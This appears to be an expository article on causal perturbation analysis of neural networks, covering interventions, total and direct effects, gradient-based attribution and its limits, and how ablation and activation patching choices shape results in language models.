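# Causal perturbation analysis of neural networks: how internal interventions propagate

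## Networks as dynamical systems, and what an intervention is

In causal perturbation analysis, a researcher changes one thing inside a running neural network, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the result with an unaltered run. The unaltered run is called the reference run, the altered one is the perturbed run, and the difference between them at some later point is the response. The researcher may change the activity of a single unit, a pattern of activity across many units, or the strength of a connection. Neuroscientists have long studied brains this way by silencing or stimulating cells, and researchers now commonly use the same kind of experiment on artificial networks, including those behind chatbots.

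Observing a network often can't show whether one unit affects another. Two units may rise and fall together because one affects the other, or because both depend on a third. Changing one unit and measuring the other distinguishes these cases.

An artificial neural network is a large calculation built from simple units. Each unit has a number, called its activity, that depends on the activities of other units. The weight on each connection determines how much one unit's activity contributes to another's. Once training has set the weights, we can study how the activities depend on one another while the network runs.

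### State and update rule

Dynamical systems theory supplies the vocabulary. A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. The state, as Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define it, is the set of variables that fixes the future, given the present input, without any need to know the past. In discrete steps the rule is

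h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

where h(t) is the list of all activity values at step t, x(t) is the input arriving at that step, and F contains the weights. A second function, y(t) = G(h(t)), gives the output.

A recurrent network is the clearest example. It takes in a sequence one item at a time and applies the same F at every step, so h must hold anything it retains from earlier items. Biological circuits can be described the same way, with a differential equation in place of F. In the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a widely used simplified model, the state is the voltage across the cell membrane. This voltage decays toward a resting level, rises with incoming current, and drops to a reset value after the cell fires.

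Other networks map an input to an output in a single pass through a stack of layers. Al Mubasher and Awad class these as static, since nothing persists from one input to the next. But one can also treat the layers as steps, with the activity after layer l as the state and layer l+1 as the update rule. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) take this view in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, but caution that each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes from step to step, and that the steps end after the last layer. The idea of an attractor, a state toward which a system settles if it runs for long enough, therefore carries over only loosely.

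### The transformer

The transformer is the design behind current language models. It turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2 small as its running example. That model has 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers. Every layer reads from the vector at each token position and adds to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The state of a transformer at a given depth is the set of vectors at all positions, because the next layer's result at one position depends on the vectors at others.

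Each layer makes two additions. Attention carries information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling steps,

m = h + Attention(h)

next h = m + MLP(m)

Some models, such as the 24-layer Pythia-410M that Nishikawa and colleagues used in their experiments, compute both additions from the same h. In GPT-2, changing a layer's attention output alters what the MLP in that layer computes, whereas in Pythia the change has no effect on that MLP and first affects computation in the next layer.

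After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Experimenters often measure the logit difference, which is the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens, such as "Paris" and "Rome".

### Across depth and across time

A perturbation in a language model can travel in two directions, which *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls vertical and horizontal. It travels vertically from layer to layer within one forward pass, the computation that yields a single next-token prediction, and horizontally from one generated token to the next. Pakniyat objects that control theorists routinely conflate the two processes. The forward pass is deterministic and has a fixed length, while generation usually involves random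 sampling and continues until the text ends.

Within a forward pass, the architecture limits where a change can spread. In causal attention, each position takes input only from itself and earlier positions, so a change to the residual stream at position 7 after layer 3 cannot affect positions 1 to 6 in any layer. It can reach position 8 in layer 4 at the earliest, and only through attention, because no other component connects positions.

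To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again. To avoid repeating work, software caches the keys and values that attention needs from earlier positions. Pakniyat proves that this cache and the incoming token together determine the next prediction exactly, which makes the cache a state in the strict sense. A perturbation can reach later tokens through the cached keys and values or by changing which token the model picks. While the perturbed and unperturbed runs pick the same tokens, it can travel only through the cache. *KVFocus* (2026), a study of cache reuse, bounds the resulting difference between two runs at the newest position. The difference at one layer is at most a multiple of the difference at the layer before, plus a multiple of the differences in the cache. At the bottom layer the first term is zero because the tokens are identical, so any difference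 must come from the cache. Jaca and colleagues saw small perturbations stay hidden in the activity in this way until the two runs picked different tokens, after which the runs separated quickly.

### Overwriting a value

Researchers define an intervention exactly by using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each one that computes it from its direct causes. Drawing an arrow from every cause to its effect gives a graph. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect* how a network fits this form. The input represents the outside conditions, every activation is a variable, and the graph of the computation is the causal graph. This does not imply that the network has learned anything about causes in the world. McGrath and colleagues point out that the experimenter is in an unusual position. In most causal research the equations are unknown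 and experiments are expensive, whereas here the experimenter knows every equation and can read or overwrite any value. However, there are a huge number of variables, and they have no labels.

In a recurrent network, a unit that feeds back on itself puts a loop in the graph, and equations in a loop can fail to determine their variables. For example, "x = y and y = x" holds for every pair of equal numbers. Unrolling the network in time removes the loop, as Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) do in *Neural Network Attributions*. The unrolled graph has a separate copy of the state for each step, h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on, with arrows running only from earlier copies to later ones. A model with finitely many variables and no loops has exactly one outcome for each intervention, so every intervention on the unrolled network leads to one perturbed run. Peters and Halpern (2021) build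 on this fact in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*. Systems in continuous time have infinitely many variables, one for each instant, so they devised a broader class of models for them.

On such a graph, the intervention do(h = c), written with Judea Pearl's do-operator, replaces the equation for h with the constant c. This cuts the arrows coming into h, so upstream variables no longer affect its value. The other equations stay the same and determine the values of everything downstream of h. Because it cuts those arrows, do(h = c) differs from selecting inputs on which h happens to equal c. On those inputs, the causes of h will usually differ as well, and they may affect the output through paths that bypass h.

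### Inputs, states, weights, and how long a change lasts

Changing a network's input leaves all of its equations intact, while overwriting a state replaces that state's equation with a constant. Changing a weight alters a unit's equation, but the unit still responds to its causes. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) uses weight changes to explain the difference between a hard intervention, which fixes a value, and a soft one, which alters a mechanism. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so editing one weight changes an equation at every step of the unrolled graph.

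The effect of an intervention depends on its duration as well as its target. *Causal models for dynamical systems* (Peters, Bauer and Pfister, 2020) distinguishes an intervention on a starting value from an intervention on the law of motion. Holding a variable constant requires both, first setting it to the chosen value and then setting its rate of change to zero. For example, let a network with a single unit follow h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x(t), with the input constant at 1, so that the reference run rests at h = 2. The table gives the response, the perturbed h minus 2, after four interventions at step 0.

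| Intervention | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to h once | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Hold h at 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise the input to 1.5 for one step | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 for good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.392 | 0.5 |

A measurement at step 1 would rank the changed weight last, even though its effect matters in the long run and that of the one-time kick does not. Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, make the same point with a model of tumour growth. A treatment that removes 60 percent of the tumour at one moment but leaves the growth law unchanged only delays the return to the old equilibrium. They conclude that the effect of an intervention in such a system is a function of time, not a single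 number. A one-time kick can still have a lasting effect in a system with several resting states, because it can move the system from one to another.

Within one pass through a transformer, a one-time kick to a single component is equivalent to holding its value, because the model computes each component's output once per position. The two differ when the experimenter repeats the intervention, either at each generated token or at all layers from a chosen depth onward, as Nishikawa and colleagues do when they suppress attention.

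### Total and direct effect

Even with the target and the value settled, "the effect" of an intervention is ambiguous. Take a network with two internal units and one output:

h1 = 5

h2 = −0.8 × h1 = −4

y = h1 + h2 = 1

Setting h1 to zero also makes h2 zero if h2 can respond, so y falls from 1 to 0 and the total effect is −1. If the experimenter instead holds h2 at its reference value of −4, y falls from 1 to −4 and the direct effect is −5. The total effect measures how the output changes when h1 is removed and the rest of the network responds. The direct effect measures only what h1 adds to the output through its own connection. In this network, h2 cancels four-fifths of that contribution, so someone who knew only the total effect would think h1 was a minor component.

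McGrath and colleagues also define an indirect effect, measured by keeping h1 at 5 but giving h2 the value it would have had if h1 were zero. Then y rises from 1 to 5, an effect of +4. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total, −5 + 4 = −1, because the output is a plain sum. If y were the product of h1 and h2, each of the three effects would be +20, so the direct and indirect effects would not add up to the total.

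The direct effect also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If the experimenter treats h2 as part of the output computation, the network reduces to y = 0.2 × h1, and the direct effect of removing h1 is −1, the same as the total effect. If the experimenter finds a relay unit between h1 and y and holds that fixed too, the direct effect is zero. The total effect is −1 in every case. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) concludes that total influence is a reliable measure at any level of description, while direct influence is not. This seems a good reason to report what was held fixed alongside any direct effect, but not to abandon direct effects, since the total effect alone cannot reveal the cancellation. In a transformer, only components at the final token position can have a direct effect on the next-token logits, because the architecture routes changes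 at other positions through attention first.

### The shared procedure

The methods of perturbation analysis differ in what they change and what they measure, but they share four steps.

1. **Reference run.** Run the network on an input and record the internal values of interest along with the output.
2. **Intervention.** Run it again on the same input up to the chosen point, and change the chosen value there. The new value may be zero or an average (an ablation), a value recorded on another input (activation patching), or the old value plus a small amount.
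3. **Continued run.** Let the remaining equations compute everything downstream. For a direct effect, hold the components in between at their recorded values.
4. **Response.** Subtract the reference run from the perturbed run, at the output or at any internal site after the change.

The two runs must differ only in the intervention. Jaca and colleagues therefore had their model always choose the highest-scoring token, so that random sampling could not make the runs differ.

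A small example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) goes through all four steps. The network has two inputs, and its answer is "true" when the output is above zero. On the input (0, 1), the reference run gives h1 = −0.34, h2 = 0.94 and an output of −1.2, so the answer is "false". Overwriting h1 with 1.34 while keeping the input unchanged gives an output of 0.48, so the response is 1.68 and the answer changes to "true".

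## What attribution from outputs measures and what it leaves out

In many methods for explaining a network's output, the researcher runs the network without intervening and computes a score for each input or component, representing its share of the output. This is output-based attribution. It takes far less computation than measuring interventions, because one backward pass, which is also used in training, yields a gradient for every input and internal unit at once, whereas interventions need a separate run for each one.

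### Gradient times input

The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives the simplest attribution score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this score to the product of coefficient and feature value that practitioners inspect in linear models.

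In a linear model, this score correctly predicts the effect of setting an input to zero. If y = 4a + 2b and a = 3, the score of a is 12, and setting a to zero lowers y by 12. The same holds for internal units of a linear network, provided the gradient counts every path from the unit to the output. In the earlier network, h1 = 5, h2 = −0.8 × h1 and y = h1 + h2. The gradient of y with respect to h1 is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the score of h1 is 0.2 × 5 = 1. This matches the drop in y when h1 is set to zero and h2 changes with it.

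Nonlinear networks break this agreement. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, although setting x to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. The score extrapolates in a straight line from the effect of a very small change.

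### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient over a path instead of reading it at one point. The researcher picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x. The integrated gradient of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

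where F is the network and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximates the integral.

The scores satisfy an axiom called completeness, which requires them to add up to the difference between the two outputs:

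Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Integrated gradients divide the change in output, from baseline to actual input, among the individual inputs, but more than one division can be reasonable. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x1. The Shapley-Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes. It assigns one half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective. Interventions give a third result. Resetting either input to zero, with the other left alone, takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input has an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, so scores that must total 1 cannot match both.

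Chattopadhyay and colleagues apply integrated gradients to y = ab with baseline (2, 2). For the input (3, 5), a scores about 3.5 and b about 7.5. For (3, 100), a scores about 51 and b about 245, though a has moved from 2 to 3 in both cases. They call this misleading because a's score depends on the value of b. Their objection seems too strong, because the effect of an intervention on a also depends on b. Returning a to 2 lowers the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second. The problem is that the score of 51 matches neither this effect of 100 nor the effect of 2 that the same change has when b is at its baseline. It is the average effect of that change as b goes from 2 to 100 along the path.

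### Direct logit attribution

In transformers, researchers often score a component by what it writes straight into the output. Let v be the vector that an attention head adds to the residual stream at the final position, and let u₊ and u₋ be the vectors that the model uses to turn the residual stream into logits for two candidate tokens. The head's score is then

s = v · (u₊ − u₋)

This method, direct logit attribution, measures how much the head's own output favours one token over the other if nothing later in the network uses or alters it. For h1 in the small network above, the score is 5, which is the size of its direct effect, but the total effect of removing h1 is a drop of only 1. Both numbers are correct, but an analyst who mistakes the direct effect for the total effect will overestimate the drop.

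*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses the score to rank attention heads, but does not assume that the score decomposes the effect of an intervention. The final normalization rescales the residual stream nonlinearly, and later components may also respond nonlinearly. The paper therefore runs two separate tests on the selected heads, one that sets their outputs to zero and one that replaces them with averages from contrasting inputs.

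Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that a head in the first layer of a real four-layer language model behaves much like h1. They tracked how much of the head's output remained in the residual stream by projecting the stream onto that output. The fraction stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed 90.7 percent of it. To check that these heads were reacting to the early one, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the later heads' input. The fraction remaining after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the ordinary run.

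Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which direct logit attribution would mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The early head had a substantial score in favour of "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, using 300 random samples, its score hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the cupboard sentence to choose the word. Four other heads, picked because they scored highest on their respective prompts, lost much of their score under this test, so the method didn't fail in every case. The study covers one head in one small model. It shows that a large direct score can be an artefact of erasure, but not how often this happens.

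### Two networks that compute the same function

Integrated gradients also satisfy implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same input scores, however they work inside. Sundararajan and colleagues chose this property because training can reach different weights that compute the same function, and they did not want the explanation to depend on which weights it reached. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that attributions must therefore ignore every aspect of the implementation, including the architecture.

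Attribution from outputs leaves out how a network works inside. Suppose two networks each have two inputs, two hidden units and the output y = h1 + h2. In network A, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 is always 0. In network B, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. Both networks compute x1 + x2. The results below are for the input (3, 2) and a baseline of (0, 0).

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values (h1, h2) | (5, 0) | (3, 2) |
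| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients of the inputs | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Output after setting h2 to zero | 5 | 3 |
| Output after setting h1 to zero | 0 | 2 |

The two networks have identical input scores, but internal interventions distinguish them. A third network could have h1 = 2(x1 + x2) and h2 = −(x1 + x2), giving hidden values of (10, −5). Its input scores would again be (3, 2), but setting its second hidden unit to zero would double the output. More precise input scores would not distinguish the three networks, because the networks are the same in everything that input scores depend on.

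Some attribution methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate the axiom because they pass credit backward through the network using finite differences in place of gradients. Finite differences do not obey the chain rule in general, so the scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. Although these scores depend on the implementation, they do not measure what an internal change would do.

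### Occluded inputs and internal gradients

Some input attribution methods do intervene. Covering part of an image and watching the prediction change is an intervention, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat it as one. The gradient is the limit of the resulting effect, divided by the size of the change to the input, as that change shrinks to zero. The method Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose averages the effect over many values of the other inputs, but it first eliminates the hidden units by substituting their equations into one another. This leaves only a function from inputs to outputs, so the method is causal but cannot distinguish network A from network B. Distinguishing them requires intervening inside the network.

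Attribution scores for inputs can agree well with the measured effects of changing those inputs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shifted each input of a trained transformer by one standard deviation and compared the average effect on the predictions with gradient-based scores. The two were strongly correlated on linear and nonlinear data, and matched more closely on linear data.

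A gradient with respect to an internal unit also gives causal information, since it predicts the response to a small change in that unit. Attribution patching extends the prediction to larger changes by multiplying the gradient by the planned change. This prediction can be badly wrong. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of replacing components with their averages ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five training runs. Near the end of training, the gradients were small and mostly noise.

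The remedy there was to apply integrated gradients to one component at a time, along a path from the component's average value to its actual value. Because only one variable changes, the sum in the completeness axiom has a single term, so the score must equal the effect of the replacement, apart from the error of approximating the integral. But computing the score requires running the network with that component at a series of altered values. This is a perturbation experiment done in small steps, so it loses attribution's advantage of needing less computation.

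A rough prediction may be enough for screening. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this by altering every connection individually in a model of fly vision, whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections, and comparing the measured effects with attribution scores. The experiment replaced each connection with an average value. Scores calculated for that replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, while scores calculated for setting the connection to zero had a correlation of 0.126. Both sets of scores still ranked the important connections high. Among the connections with the largest true effects, however, the correlation was 0.783 for the matched scores and only 0.132 for the mismatched ones. This supports using attribution to decide which connections to test, and then taking the size of each effect from the test.

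### The impossibility theorems

Two networks can differ inside and compute the same function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that input scores can also fail to distinguish networks that respond differently to a change in the input. Its theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

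Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a given input, feature, and small range around the feature's value, some model exists for every combination of output behavior over that range and attribution score for the feature. A model whose output rises with the feature can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls. As a result, no test based only on the score can guarantee a better trade-off between correct detections and false alarms than random guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline reaches outside the small range and that the class of models is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are.

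With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, the score is 1 whether the function is rising, falling or flat at the input. With more features the argument is longer, but it also works by altering the function far from the input, which changes the score without changing the local behaviour.

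Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not limited to the worst case. They first considered the simple functions ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 with a probability between one quarter and one half. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied individual features by up to 10 percent of their range and recorded how the output changed. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local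 methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

The theorems allow reliable attribution in two cases. Most methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Outside these cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. For ten features, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1 percent response to a 5 percent change more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so querying with this guarantee is practical only for small problems.

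*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. The proof, checked with the proof assistant Lean, uses the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. Implementation invariance does not remove this limit, because it applies only to networks that compute exactly the same function.

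### Contribution decomposition

Attribution need not stop at the inputs. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, extend integrated gradients to hidden units. As the input moves from the baseline to the actual image, each hidden unit's value moves too, and its contribution is

C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_j) × (dh_j/dα) dα

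The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the unit, and the second is the unit's response to the changing input. The hidden contributions are (5, 0) in network A and (3, 2) in network B, so they distinguish the two networks. These contributions still may not reveal a backup unit that contributes nothing until another unit fails.

Melander and colleagues computed contributions to the highest logit in ResNet-50, an image classifier, for 50,000 images. They added up the contributions within each channel, a group of units that detect the same feature at different places in the image. They then trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct these totals from recurring combinations of channels, which they called modes. The reconstruction explained 85 percent of the variance on average. Contributions involved fewer channels per image than activity did, and a highly active channel could have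 a negative contribution, lowering the predicted class's logit.

Melander and colleagues tested the modes by ablation. For the class "black widow", removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the two most relevant modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, contributions were a more reliable guide than activity to which channels to remove. They call contributions a direct causal measure, but the scores are computed from gradients, and the causal evidence comes from these ablations. The study compared contributions with activity, not with the measured effect of removing each channel in turn, so it does not show how closely contributions match those effects.

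Computing the contributions for all 50,000 images took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours when using the product of activity and gradient instead. Ablations were less effective in a vision transformer. Removing an entire attention or MLP layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10 percent, because the residual stream still carried information past it. For the same reason, the contributions within such a layer do not add up to the output.

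### Matryoshka attribution

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to learn scores that predict their results. Each component of a language model starts with a score of zero. At every training step, the method draws a random number k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It then runs the model with each component set to a blend of its own value and its value on a contrasting input. A weight of 1 keeps the component's own value, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the contrasting value. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model still gives its original answer. Because k varies during training, the top 10, top 100 or top 1,000 components in the final ranking should each be enough to preserve that answer.

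This method changes internal values and observes the output at every step, so it is no longer output-based attribution, but the two are closely related. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are essentially integrated gradients with their mean subtracted and extra weight on the middle of the path. Further training moves the scores away from this form. The impossibility theorems do not apply, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores do not have to sum to a fixed total. This does not guarantee that the method works, and the case for it rests on its results.

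Those come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and language model. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the others with their values from a contrasting input, and measures how much of the original logit difference survives. It averages this over many sizes of the kept set. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the official test for ranking connections between components, against 1.95 for the next best entry. The table compares methods for ranking whole components, a task on which Matryoshka attribution averaged 2.06.

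| Method | Passes through the model per task | Average shortfall against Matryoshka attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 100–1,000 | 1.60 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 0.78 |
| Replacing one component at a time | 63,000–144,000 | 0.92 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | – |

Integrated gradients did slightly better than replacing components one at a time, and used a fraction of the compute. The replacements measure each component's effect correctly, but the benchmark measures how well a set of components works together, and individual effects need not add up to the effect of the set. Arora and colleagues note that a complete account of n components would require intervening on every subset, which takes 2^n runs. Single-component interventions are therefore not automatically the best standard for questions about groups.

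The advantage of Matryoshka attribution also depends on the measure. The benchmark's score gives most of its weight to large sets, and it can exceed 1 because the logit difference has no upper limit. Arora and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which gives more weight to small sets and depends only on whether the model still prefers the original answer. On this measure, using their validation data, Matryoshka attribution scored 0.48 for whole components and integrated gradients scored almost the same, at 0.47. For connections, integrated gradients scored higher, at about 0.93 compared with 0.83 for Matryoshka attribution.

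## Choosing what to change, where and by how much

The measured effect of an intervention depends on which part of the network the experimenter changes, what new value they give it, which inputs they compare and how they score the output. Different choices can identify different components of the same model as important.

### Replacement values

A component's activity varies around an average. On an input x it is

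h(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average over a reference set of inputs and δ(x) is the part specific to x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to compare two common ablations. Setting the activity to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only δ(x). If a unit averages 4 and has the value 5 on the current input, zero ablation takes away 5 and mean ablation takes away 1. The table extends the comparison to other replacement values.

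| New value | Removes | Preserves | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Average and input-specific part | Nothing | Does the network need this component's output at all? |
| Dataset mean | Input-specific part | Average | Does it need what the component computes about this input? |
| Value from a random input | Information about this input | Average and usual range of values | Does wrong information here change the output? |
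| Old value plus noise | Detail, more of it as the noise grows | A blurred old value | How precise must the information be? |
| Value from a matched input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | Whatever they share | Does the component carry this difference? |
| Old value plus a direction | Nothing | Old value | Is more of this pattern enough to change the output? |

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made an early systematic comparison of such choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the vectors of key words or by swapping in matched words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored parts of the clean run and measured how far the right answer recovered. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, recovery after noise had a clear peak around layer 16, as earlier causal tracing studies had reported.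 With matched words the peak was weak, and across settings it was two to five times lower than with noise.

Their other main test was indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had mapped a circuit of attention heads for this task in 2022. Noise and matched words identified different heads from that circuit, and both missed most of the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name into the prediction.

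*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, because nothing makes it a neutral value for the network. If later layers rely on μ as a constant offset, zero ablation does damage unrelated to the current input. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured how much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters by ablating grammar-related units in several language models. The performance drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activities in the five models are very close to zero, so the two ablations are almost the same, while GPT-2's averages are often far from zero.

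Changing the ablation method can change the size of an effect without changing the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the same language-related neurons in Qwen2.5-32B in different ways. Replacing their activations with values from contrasting inputs lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 percentage points, while replacing them with averages lowered it by 6.2. Under both methods, the neurons mattered far more for language than for other tasks.

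Noise and zeroing can also differ in how much their effects depend on which units are changed. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged models to imitate the naming errors of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. The results depended much more on the choice of units within a layer under zeroing, with a coefficient of variation of 23.6 percent, than under noise, with 5.3 percent. Noise is a graded form of damage, and an ablation can also be graded by removing only part of a component's activity.

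### The site

The site of an intervention can be a single unit, an attention head, the output of a whole layer, or the residual stream at one token position. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with coarse sites and moving to finer ones. Patching the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed at that position so far, so it can locate information but not identify the component that put it there. Patching one head's output tests that head's effect, which may be small if several heads contribute to the same behavior.

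Many features are spread over many units, so experimenters also patch subspaces, which are sets of directions in the state. For a single direction v of length 1, the patched state is

x_patched = x + (v · x_source − v · x) v

This gives x the source's value along v and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) notes that patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same site. The rest of the source state may push the output in the opposite direction.

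A site can also be a group of components. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. Restoring a window can block corrupted information from flowing between its layers, or restore a computation that needs several of them, so the peak effect should be attributed to the whole window rather than to its central layer.

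### Matched inputs

The choice of matched inputs determines what a patch can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the processing of the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the processing of the language. A patch cannot reveal anything that both inputs share, so patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the same sentence about Joe Biden won't locate a component that only signals that the answer is a country.

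To separate choosing a multiple-choice answer from attaching a letter to it, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two contrasts, one that swaps the correct option's symbol and one that swaps its content. Zhang and Nanda found that their results depended heavily on which words they corrupted. They missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John" in the sentence task, but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first mentions of both names.

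Position-by-position patching also requires the two inputs to line up. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of three short Python snippets. In each set, the names and comments agree with the code in one version, a name or comment conflicts with it in another, and the code itself has changed in the third. The versions differ in one or two places, and every model in the study splits each change into the same number of tokens. The team kept only pairs that produced a conflict in at least one model, so the results don't measure how often misleading comments matter.

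### The output measure

Researchers can score a response by the probability of the right answer, the logit difference, accuracy, or the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole predicted distribution has moved. These scores can disagree because probabilities are not proportional to logits. Adding 2 to one token's logit raises its probability to 73 percent if it starts at 27 percent, but only to 0.7 percent if it starts at 0.1 percent.

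In GPT-2 XL, the choice of measure changed how much more important the last token of the subject seemed than its middle tokens for recalling a fact. With matched words, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring MLPs at the last token had 4.33 times the effect of restoring them at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times the effect when they measured the logit difference.

Measuring probability can also miss components that suppress the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda's word swap had already lowered the right name's average probability to 0.03. One head that suppresses that name lowered it by a further 0.022, short of their detection threshold of about 0.027, but they detected the head with the logit difference.

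Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because it ignores components that raise the scores of both answers equally. But it can increase either because the right answer's score rose or because the wrong answer's score fell. If a corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, a patch that merely breaks the model can therefore appear to restore the right one. They suggest checking the two scores separately and computing several measures, which takes little extra computation once the runs are done.

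### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

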